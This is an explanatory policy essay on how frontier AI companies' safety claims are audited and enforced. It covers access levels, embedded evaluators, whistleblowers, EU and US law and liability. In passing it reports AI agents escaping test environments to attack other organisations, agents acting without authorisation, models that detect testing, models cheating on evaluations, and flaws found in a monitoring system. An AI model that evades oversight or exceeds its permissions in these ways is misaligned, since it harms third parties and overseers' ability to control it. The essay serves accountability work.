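Testers have *black-box access* when they can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least this much access. This access provides concrete evidence about the system, and a tester can easily query an AI model many times. The paper's claim that the results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice is too strong for models that can detect when someone is testing them.

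*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) explains what testers miss when they have only black-box access. A model has too many possible inputs to test them all, so testers have to guess which ones matter, and they can easily miss a model that misbehaves only when the input contains a particular phrase. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

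Testers with black-box access also can't study the parts of a system separately. Suppose a model complies with 30% of dangerous requests, and a separate filter blocks 99% of those answers. An outsider sees dangerous answers to 0.3% of the dangerous requests. A second model that has no filter and complies with 0.3% of dangerous requests looks the same from outside. If someone steals both models and removes the filter, the first will give dangerous answers 100 times as often as the second.

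### Examining the model and its records

Casper and colleagues compared black-box access with two deeper kinds. *White-box access* lets an auditor see the model's weights and internal calculations and train it further. The auditor can then search systematically for inputs that cause failures, and find out whether a little extra training brings out a dangerous ability that the model normally doesn't show. *Outside-the-box access* covers the company's code, training data, documentation and internal test results. Auditors need it to discover that a company left out a bad result, because examining the model can't show how many tests the company ran.

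A company can give an auditor white-box access without handing over a copy of the model. The auditor can run any analysis on the company's own computers but cannot copy the weights, an arrangement Casper and colleagues call "de facto" white-box access.

In January 2024, outside audits of the leading models consisted mostly of black-box tests, as far as the public knew. Most evaluators still had no more access than ordinary users in December 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues. But a few have since received much more access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning.

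A later METR investigation shows how deep access can add to what a company has published. METR estimated in November 2026 that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of "at least" 1.5 times six weeks earlier. Both estimates could be correct, but a regulator who planned around 1.5 would have expected slower progress. The public cannot fully check METR's figure, because METR's published report leaves out some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk.

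#### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same favourable conclusion after very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" so that readers can tell how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Typical work | What auditors can find | What they can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; tests of several versions of one system, with some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps between policies and documents | Any deliberate concealment; a gap between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
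| 2, moderate | Several months; partial access to internals, samples of logs, staff interviews | Careless practice; selective reporting of good results | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; full access and continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that also compromises the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
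| 4, very high | Continuous; also hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, auditors mostly rely on the company to tell them what exists, so they can find weak tests and some false statements but few omissions. Level 2 is the lowest level at which an auditor could expect to catch a company that ran five batches of tests and reported only the one that found no problems. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 soon for the most advanced companies, but did not yet consider levels 3 and 4 feasible. They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first level 1 audits.

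These costs are loose estimates, and several of the paper's authors work for organisations that could sell such audits, including METR and Apollo Research. The levels still help readers judge how much an audit's findings show. For example, a report of no hidden training runs is weak evidence if the auditor spent three weeks testing one product.

An audit can also describe one product accurately but give a misleading picture of the company as a whole, a problem Brundage and colleagues call "portfolio blindness". The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran partly on a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so even an excellent audit of its public models could have missed the danger.

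### What the state laws will check

The Illinois audits, which begin in 2028, will use a standard of substantial compliance, which is better suited for finding false statements and broken promises than for finding weak tests. If a company's framework promises only a brief survey of its staff, the company complies by carrying out that survey. An auditor could criticise the method but might still have to conclude that the company followed its framework.

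The depth of the audits will depend largely on how broadly companies and courts read the duty to give the auditor whatever the audit reasonably requires. A broad reading would support a level 2 audit, with logs and staff interviews, while a narrow one could limit the auditor to reading documents. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, about the price of a level 2 audit, so it gives a company only a weak financial reason to have the audit done.

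California has considered two bills on auditors since it dropped the audit requirement from SB 53. SB 813 would have the state approve private bodies to check AI developers' safety measures, and an early version gave the developers they certified some protection against lawsuits over injuries. That protection would encourage companies to volunteer, but it would also give them more reason to seek a lenient certifier. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and would give people a way to report an auditor's misconduct. As drafted in 2025, neither bill required developers to hire an auditor.

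### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in independent evaluators with the same access as employees. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. An evaluator who works at a company for months can learn of things that nobody would include in the documents given to a visiting auditor, such as a meeting at which managers decided to skip a test.

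Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, then gave six METR researchers employee-level access in October. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes three tiers of evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier, including the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. METR was the only evaluator in the top tier. Anthropic has encouraged its staff to talk to METR as openly as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks.

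OpenAI had already tried something similar for three weeks in July and August, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test its system for monitoring AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, which OpenAI says it has fixed in its production safeguards, though neither group has verified this, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

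| | OpenAI's pilot | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside researchers | 2 | 6 | 6, for four months |
| Access | Code, documents and some technical staff; company escorts and devices | Office, work laptops and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and researchers |
| What the company may remove from the published report | Sensitive information | Customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
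| May the evaluators discuss what it removed? | No | Yes | Yes, how removals affect their conclusions |

The last row matters most for finding omissions. In the pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. Under the later agreements, readers can learn that something important is missing, though they may not learn the missing facts, and a regulator with the power to demand documents would then know what to ask for.

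In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This reduces the risk of publishing a rumour but lets OpenAI delay a finding. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

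Apollo's assignment is a good example of verification because it starts from four specific claims. One is that OpenAI's models have not tried to undermine their developers' safeguards during internal use. Apollo can search the records for a counterexample, which it couldn't do with a claim such as "we take internal risks seriously".

Both companies allow this access voluntarily. They decide whom to invite and what to show them, and could presumably end the arrangement after a critical report.

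### Employees who report wrongdoing

An employee may be the only person who can reveal an omission that left no record. If a manager tells a team in a meeting not to write down a bad result, even an auditor with full access to the files may find nothing. Employees can also point an auditor to the right file, which saves weeks of searching. They are less reliable at identifying weak tests, since the employees who designed a test may believe it is sound.

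SB 53 protects whistleblowers who work for frontier developers and requires companies to keep an internal reporting process, as McGuireWoods' *California’s First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements* summarises. The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. They can go to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or people in the company who can act on the report. An engineer outside the safety team who discovers a false report would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

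The list of protected recipients also leaves out private evaluators such as METR and Apollo. This gap became more important in October 2026, when OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. One wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. OpenAI disputes their account, and the public evidence does not show who is right.

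A company has legitimate reasons to control who receives its secrets, but employees who expect to lose their jobs for an unapproved conversation will tell an embedded evaluator very little. A legislature could protect disclosures to evaluators the company has let in, as long as those evaluators have a duty to keep trade secrets confidential.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor who finds a false report also has to be willing to say so. The best experimental evidence on this comes from Gujarat, India, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator for two years (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

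Since 1996, Gujarat had required factories that could cause heavy pollution to hire an auditor, who measured their emissions three times a year and reported to the state. As safeguards, the state limited each audit team to 15 factories a year, barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could revoke a dishonest auditor's licence. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

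The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers, not the factory, chose the auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

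Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and a suspicious number of readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to file such a false report, which would bring the rate down to about 6%. Some firms worked under both systems at once, and the improvement held when the researchers compared each firm's work under the two, so the new system did not merely attract more honest firms.

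Average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations at factories under the new system, mostly because the dirtiest ones cleaned up. The regulator saved its harshest penalties, including cutting off a factory's electricity, for the worst violations, so the dirtiest factories had the most to fear from honest audits. An honest audit of an AI company might change its behavior less if the company faced only a $1 million fine.

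Duflo and colleagues introduced the four parts together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. They argue that the parts support one another. With higher pay alone, auditors could take the money and still give the factory a favorable report, and repeat measurements would do little to deter them if they still needed a reputation for leniency to get hired.

The new arrangements at AI companies lack most of these protections. Tom's Guide reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that Anthropic chose Accenture, will pay it directly, and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture has more to lose from offending Anthropic than an auditor with no other contracts there, though this doesn't show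 that it will be lenient. Even an evaluator that takes no money depends on the company's goodwill for access to its next model.

Ordinary independence rules may also be hard to apply when there are so few clients. Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees. An audit firm that worked only for six frontier developers, all paying the same amount, would get almost 17% of its income from each.

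Illinois could apply the lesson from Gujarat by choosing the auditors itself and paying them from a fund financed by a fee on developers. Level 2 audits of a dozen developers, at $1 million each, would require $12 million a year, plus the cost of repeating some of the work. Brundage and colleagues mention similar funds, industry levies and payment by insurers as alternatives, but don't recommend one because there is so little evidence of how well they work.

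Repeat checks would be harder to interpret for AI than for pollution. In Gujarat, both teams measured the same pollutants in the same way. METR alone got three very different estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol by scoring the model's cheating in different ways. A disagreement between two auditors therefore would not prove that either was dishonest. The state would have to specify the method in advance, or have the second auditor start by rerunning the first one's procedure exactly.

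### Whether there are enough auditors

The main practical objection to compulsory audits is that too few people are qualified to do them. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety assessments of frontier AI. METR has 21 to 50 staff, Apollo has 15 to 20, and the UK's AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff. The EU's Code of Practice already allows for a shortage, since it requires outside evaluations only if a company can find a qualified evaluator. Between 20 October and 5 November 2026, METR published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report and one of OpenAI's monitoring, so one small nonprofit is checking both companies at the centre of the debate.

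A compulsory audit with too few auditors could be worse than none, because rushed auditors would approve reports they had barely read. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents.

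The objection is much stronger against level 3 audits than against level 2. Suppose a level 2 audit takes ten specialists six months, or five person-years. Auditing a dozen companies every year would then take 60 full-time specialists, a fifth of the field if it has 300. Level 3 audits, with permanent teams of 30 at each company, would take 360, more than the whole field. A state could reasonably require level 2 audits within a few years, but not level 3.

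Auditors also don't have to check everything if they choose what to check at random. Suppose a company makes 100 factual claims in its reports, ten of them false, and auditors thoroughly investigate 20. They have about a 90% chance of picking at least one false claim. If only one claim is false, the chance drops to 20%, so auditors should always check the few claims that matter most and sample the rest. Sampling works only for claims the company has made, so it can't find a test that the company never mentioned.

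The number of auditors can grow too. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers, who already have many of the technical skills, and letting a lead auditor hire specialists in fields such as biosecurity. Ordinary security auditors could check much of the protection around model weights, though they would need help with weaknesses specific to AI.

Recruiting people from AI companies is harder, because many of them own shares in the companies they would audit. Brundage and colleagues would bar anyone with a direct stake in a company from leading its audit, but would let them do narrow technical work on it if they disclose the stake. The companies also compete for the same people. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues wrote a report on SB 53, and since then one of them has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser to the report has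 joined OpenAI.

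## From a report to a fine or a court judgment

When an employee, an auditor or an outside tester casts doubt on a company's report, an authority still has to gather proof. In the earlier example, a company's framework promised extra safeguards for any model that scored above 30% on a set of hacking tasks. The company reported a score of 20% and released its model without those safeguards. Suppose an employee now tells the authorities that the company ran the test five times and that the model scored 41% in one of the unreported runs.

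The European Commission can investigate an AI company, test its model and impose a fine itself. In California and New York, the Attorney General has to investigate and then convince a court.

### From a request to a fine in the EU

The Commission's AI Office usually begins with technical dialogue with the company. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes this as the office's "first tool of choice" and explains that the office may use its formal powers where dialogue is not enough. A tip like the one in the example could reach the office through the online whistleblower tool described in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

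The first formal step is a *request for information* under Article 91 of the AI Act. The Commission can demand the documentation that the Act requires a company to keep, along with anything else it needs to assess compliance. It doesn't have to show that a breach is likely. The Commission must state the purpose of the request, specify the information it wants, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The company remains responsible for the answer even if its lawyers supplied it. In the example, the Commission would ask for the date and result of every test run.

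If the answers are insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the rules for these evaluations. The Commission can request ordinary remote access, the model's weights and source code, or anything in between, including every level of access that employees have. It can also make the company switch off logging of the testers' activity, which makes it harder for the company to learn which questions they asked. The model might still detect that it is being tested. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is building its own secure environments for this work.

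The Commission may appoint independent experts, but it has to take into account any contract they had with an AI company in at least the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo Research signed agreements with OpenAI in November 2026, so the Commission would have to weigh those contracts before appointing either to test a model during 2027. By inviting in embedded evaluators, companies may therefore leave the Commission with fewer experts to choose from.

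Under Article 93, the Commission can require a company to reduce a systemic risk only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Oddly, the article does not set this condition for the harsher measures of restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, which only have to be necessary and appropriate. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation also lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and an initial examination of the evidence suggests a breach.

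To fine a company under Article 101, the Commission must find that it acted intentionally or negligently. Before imposing the fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, plus supporting evidence. The company can then challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

| Step | What the Commission must show | Document that would show it in the example |
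|---|---|---|
| Request for information | That it needs the information to assess compliance | The model report with its single score |
| Evaluation of the model | That the answers are insufficient, or that it is investigating a systemic risk | The company's reply, if it leaves out the other four runs |
| Measures to reduce a systemic risk | A serious and substantiated concern after an evaluation | The Commission's own test results |
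| Fine for breaking the Act | A breach, committed intentionally or negligently | The five test logs, and messages showing who knew of the 41% |
| Fine for a false answer | An incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, given intentionally or negligently | The reply, and one log that contradicts it |

A false answer is the easiest of these breaches to prove, and it carries the same maximum fine. If the company replies that it ran the test once, the Commission can compare the reply with the logs, without having to establish that the model was dangerous or decide what the framework meant. A fine over the missing safeguards would take more work, because Article 101 fines are for breaches of the Act itself. The Commission would have to show that the release violated the company's duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The broken 30% promise would be evidence of a violation but might not be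 enough to prove it.

A company that refuses to let the Commission test its model faces the same maximum fine, and the Commission always notices a refusal. Refusing would benefit the company only if keeping the testers out was worth more to it than the fine and it expected the Commission not to restrict the model anyway.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine. If the company gave a false answer on 1 March 2027, the deadline would be March 2032. A further request for information in 2029 would restart the five years, but the Commission could not impose a fine after March 2037, not counting time in court. A test log that the company deleted after one year would be missing for most of that period. The Commission can also reopen a case that it closed on the basis of misleading information.

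### The Commission's first requests

The Commission gained these powers on 2 August 2026. On 26 August, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that a spokesman had confirmed that requests had gone to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Mondaq incorrectly dates the first requests to 29 August, possibly because of a LinkedIn post that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, published that weekend. *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026) quotes the post.

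The requests covered copyright and the safety and security of models, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). The Commission did not name the recipients because these were "simple requests for information", its spokesman said in TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*. His figure of more than 30 companies covered both subjects together, but Mondaq applies it only to companies that had not published a training-data summary, so it is unclear how many companies had to answer questions about safety.

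Virkkunen gave more detail in a November interview reported in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The safety requests to the largest companies covered how they use outside experts to test their models and how they monitor models after release. The companies had replied, and the AI Office was analysing their answers.

The Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations. It first contacted them about this in October, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, and sent further questions on 6 November. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents took place in Europe.

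Virkkunen said both companies had already filed incident reports under the Act, but the Commission still had no overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and she added that companies don't always know what their own agents are doing. After several months of required reporting, the Commission could not count the incidents. It can send the companies questions under Article 91, but it will learn only what they know themselves.

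Bloomberg's sources expected the Commission to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027. The companies could invoke the Act's research exemptions because the models were still in testing, but the sources thought the incidents might count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission replied that it had only sent requests and was assessing the answers. It fines large technology companies under its other digital laws, and according to etailment, it fined Google €890 million in July under the Digital Markets Act.

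### Investigation and lawsuit in the American states

An American Attorney General normally starts with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents or testify, and then files a civil lawsuit. In the example, California would have one advantage over the Commission, because SB 53 penalises a large developer for not following its own framework. The state would not have to show that the model was dangerous.

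The state would first have to prove that the law covers the company. For this it would need figures for the company's revenue, which accounts can show, and for the computation used to train the model, which few developers publish. What further evidence it needs depends on the breach.

| Alleged breach | What the state must prove | Most useful records |
|---|---|---|
| Missing document | The company released a model or missed a deadline without publishing the document | Release date; archived copies of the company's website |
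| False statement | The statement was materially false or misleading | The published report; all test logs; messages about the results |
| Broken framework | What the promise meant, and that the company did something else | The framework in force on that date; test results; the release decision |
| Unreported incident | The event met the legal definition, and the company knew of it | Agent logs; security alerts; records of injury or damage |

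SB 53 excuses a false statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. So the state would want to know who had seen the 41% result before the company published the 20%. The company would have a decent defence if the other four runs had failed for technical reasons and the engineers had recorded this at the time, but not if a manager had written "use the low one".

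#### The record in California

California Attorney General Rob Bonta prepared for AI cases before SB 53 took effect, with plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, 2025). By February 2026 he was building an AI accountability programme and investigating xAI over sexualised images its chatbot produced of people without their consent (Reuters, *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026).

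Bonta also had authority over OpenAI under a binding agreement the company signed when he cleared its restructuring in 2025. The agreement included security commitments, among them an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report, mentions the agreement in its account of the investigation. The committee's minutes could show whether it reviewed the models behind the attack, and might prove that OpenAI broke a commitment, even where SB 53 does not apply.

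Bonta's lawsuit, filed on 16 November, rests on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The unfair competition law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, including statements likely to deceive the public. To prove a public nuisance, the state has to show a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as health or safety. Neither law requires the state to prove that the attack was a "critical safety incident". OpenAI's published policies can serve as evidence under both laws, because they record what the company told the public and which dangers it knew about.

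#### New York, Alabama and the FTC

On 17 November, New York Attorney General Letitia James created the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) unit. It will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and lend technical experts to other investigations. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) notes that the office has encouraged AI employees to come forward with complaints. The firm advises companies to check that their public claims about AI match their documented practices.

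States without a frontier AI law have acted too. On 24 August, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, three weeks after joining the other states' letter to the company.

An official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, confirmed on 30 September that the agency is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The FTC enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices, which could also apply to published safety claims. It usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can order the company to stop, and it can seek penalties if the company disobeys.

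By late November 2026, no authority had announced a fine under SB 53 or under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The laws of New York and Illinois were not yet in force.

### What an injured person has to prove

Private individuals cannot sue under the state AI laws, but they can sue a developer under ordinary negligence law. Suppose a clinic uses an AI agent to manage its records, the agent changes a dose without permission, and a patient falls ill. To win, the patient has to prove four things.

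| Element | Question for the court | Records that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Did the developer have to guard against this kind of harm to people like the patient? | Risk assessments; the safety framework; reports of similar incidents |
| Breach | Did it take reasonable care? | Test logs; monitoring settings; the decision to release |
| Causation | Would reasonable care have prevented the injury? | The agent's log from that day; the model version; tests of the missing safeguard |
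| Harm | What did the patient suffer? | Medical records; bills; lost wages |

The patient holds only the records in the last row. The documents that the AI laws require would help with the first two rows. If the company's framework lists unauthorised actions by agents as a danger, the company can hardly argue that such actions were unforeseeable. If the company promised a test in its framework but never ran it, the patient can argue that the company was careless by its own standards, though the court would still decide what reasonable care required.

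Causation is harder to prove. A model report describes the model in general, so the patient also needs the log of what the agent did that day. She must then show that the missing safeguard would more likely than not have stopped the change. It would support her case if the company's own tests showed that the safeguard blocks 70% of unauthorised changes, whereas a figure of 40% would suggest that she would probably have been injured even with the safeguard, so proving the company careless would not be enough. Courts are wary of deciding a case on one percentage, so both sides would look for evidence about this particular failure.

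### Public safety claims in Florida's lawsuit

People who sue a company usually have to base their complaint on what they already know, without seeing its internal records. The judge can dismiss the complaint if it doesn't allege enough facts. Florida's case against OpenAI shows how much of a case plaintiffs can build from public statements.

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026 under the state's consumer-protection law and the law of public nuisance. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety and reliability of ChatGPT, and that the chatbot helped mass shooters, encouraged suicides and left children addicted. OpenAI may contest all of these allegations.

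The Attorney General makes the allegations "upon personal knowledge as to all public statements made by the Defendants". Everything else is alleged "upon information and belief", which means that the state believes it but cannot yet vouch for it. OpenAI's public statements, such as its web pages and advertisements, would also be hard to keep out of the trial, because American courts generally allow a party's own statements as evidence against it.

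The complaint contrasts these statements with evidence against them. It begins with a passage from OpenAI's page on parental controls, to which the state replies "Not so" in its first numbered paragraph. It quotes the company's claim that safety is "core to our mission", social media posts assuring parents that the product is safe for teenagers, and Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". It then cites an international study in which AI chatbots gave faulty answers to about 45% of questions about the news, and points out that the company's advertisements did not mention that ChatGPT can be wrong.

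Some of these comparisons are weak. The 45% figure covers several companies' chatbots answering only questions about news, so it cannot show how often ChatGPT is wrong about cars or recipes. OpenAI could argue that "Ph.D. level experts" is sales talk too vague to be false, and courts often accept that defence. The claims about parental controls are more useful to the state because a witness can test whether a control works as described.

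A company's statement also doesn't show what the company knew. The state accuses OpenAI of releasing ChatGPT "despite knowing the danger", and it will need internal documents to prove that. A published safety framework with specific promises would give a plaintiff a better starting point than advertising.

A company worried about lawsuits like Florida's can remove a voluntary promise from its website, but it cannot avoid the risk by publishing nothing where the law requires a framework or a model report.

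### Getting the company's records

In American courts, each side can demand relevant documents and testimony from the other before trial, a process called *discovery*. In federal cases, the material must be relevant to a claim or defence, proportionate to the needs of the case and not legally privileged. The injured patient could ask for the agent's log, the discarded test runs and the engineers' messages about them. If the developer disobeyed a court order to hand over this material, the judge could treat the disputed facts as proved.

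Most European countries have nothing as broad. The EU's Product Liability Directive narrows the gap for products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product and holds the manufacturer liable for a defect whether or not the company was careless. The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them.

Under Article 9 of the directive, a claimant who has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence it has. If the company does not comply with the order, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective. The company can then try to prove that it was not.

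| | Discovery in US federal courts | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| What a claimant needs first | A complaint that survives a motion to dismiss | Facts and evidence that make the claim plausible |
| What she can obtain | Relevant, proportionate material that is not privileged | Relevant evidence, as far as necessary and proportionate |
| If the company refuses | The judge may impose penalties, including treating facts as proved | The court must presume a defect, which the company can rebut |
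| If the company no longer has the records | Penalties if it should have kept them; the harshest require intent to deprive the other side | No specific presumption for lost records |

Because of this presumption, a company that withholds its test logs now helps the patient's case, whereas under the 1985 directive that this one replaces, withholding them could leave her unable to prove anything. She might still have to show that the defect made her ill, but under Article 10 the court presumes this too if her injury is typical of the defect. The article also lets a court presume the defect, or that it caused the injury, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that her version is likely.

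A court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. If the Commission found that a developer had breached its duty to mitigate systemic risks, a claimant could use that finding in a private claim by arguing that the duty was such a requirement. No court has ruled on that argument.

The directive would have done little about the Hugging Face attack. It compensates only individuals, for death, injury, and damage to property or data not used for work. A company whose network an agent had entered could not claim compensation under it. The directive also probably does not cover a prototype that a developer never put on the market.

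### Whether subpoenas could replace standing reports

A critic of the AI laws could argue that these powers are already enough. Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI without a frontier AI law, Florida sued before the Hugging Face attack, and California did not rely on SB 53 in its lawsuit. If authorities and victims can obtain any record they need, regular reports from every developer might only add paperwork for companies that have done nothing wrong.

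A claimant needs an injury before suing. An authority needs a suspicion before investigating, though more for practical reasons than legal ones. The US Supreme Court held in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950) that an agency may investigate just to assure itself that nobody is breaking the law, and the Commission can use Article 91 without suspecting anyone. But an official still has to choose a company and know what to ask for. The states wrote to OpenAI about Hugging Face because both companies had made the attack public. Nobody outside OpenAI could have subpoenaed it about its agents' access to the Australian Medicare portal without knowing that the access had occurred.

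An authority could solve this by sending every developer the same questions each quarter. That would in effect be a reporting duty, except that companies could contest each demand separately and the questions might change between quarters.

Subpoenas and discovery can also only produce records that still exist. An American company generally has to start preserving evidence when it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, and until then it may delete logs on its normal schedule. The states' letter telling OpenAI to preserve its records, quoted in MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026), arrived 21 days after the attack ended. A company that deleted its agents' logs every two weeks could have lost the evidence by then, unless it already expected a lawsuit and had stopped the deletions. In the Medicare case, at least 72 days passed between the access in June and OpenAI's notice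 to the Australian government.

Federal officials knew of this weakness before the state laws existed. *Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), by the NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, argues that a better flow of information about AI systems would help build the records needed for enforcement. It cites the policy researcher Alex Engler, who found that many agencies had no authority to require companies to keep data, code and documentation, or to subpoena them.

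Standing reports make subpoenas more precise. An investigator who has read a framework can ask for the results of a named test on a named model, and a judge is more likely to enforce that than a demand for "all safety records". Reports also put the company's account on record before anyone is looking for a breach. In the hacking example, the employee's tip about a 41% score would show little by itself, since the company could say it had always regarded that run as the faulty one. But because the company published 20%, it has to explain why it chose that figure.

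But a report cannot replace the underlying records. SB 53 requires a company that redacts text from a published document to keep that text for five years, but it has no similar rule for the test logs behind the document. Requiring companies to keep those logs, and the logs of agents, for the same five years would take some storage, but it would give prosecutors and injured people more usable evidence than another published summary would.

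## What companies may keep secret

Suppose a developer tests a new model with its safeguards off, and the model answers 34% of 200 questions about making a pathogen well enough to satisfy a biologist. The company's framework requires extra safeguards at 40%. The testers also find three prompts that get past the existing safeguards. The public has good reason to want to know how close the model came to the threshold, but publishing the prompts would help anyone who wanted to misuse the model.

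Companies have five main arguments for withholding information: trade secrets, security, personal privacy, cost and, in the United States, freedom of speech. Most are much stronger against publishing the information than against giving it to an authority in confidence.

### The redaction rules

SB 53 lets a developer redact parts of the documents it publishes when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. According to AGORA's copy of the statute, the developer must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version and keep the unredacted text for five years. In the example, the developer could replace the prompts with a note such as "three prompts that bypass our safeguards, removed for public safety", but a note that said only "confidential" would be hard to defend.

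However, the developer has to describe a redaction only as far as the reason for it permits. A company could argue that even mentioning the three prompts would encourage attackers to look for them, and then give readers almost no explanation of the redaction.

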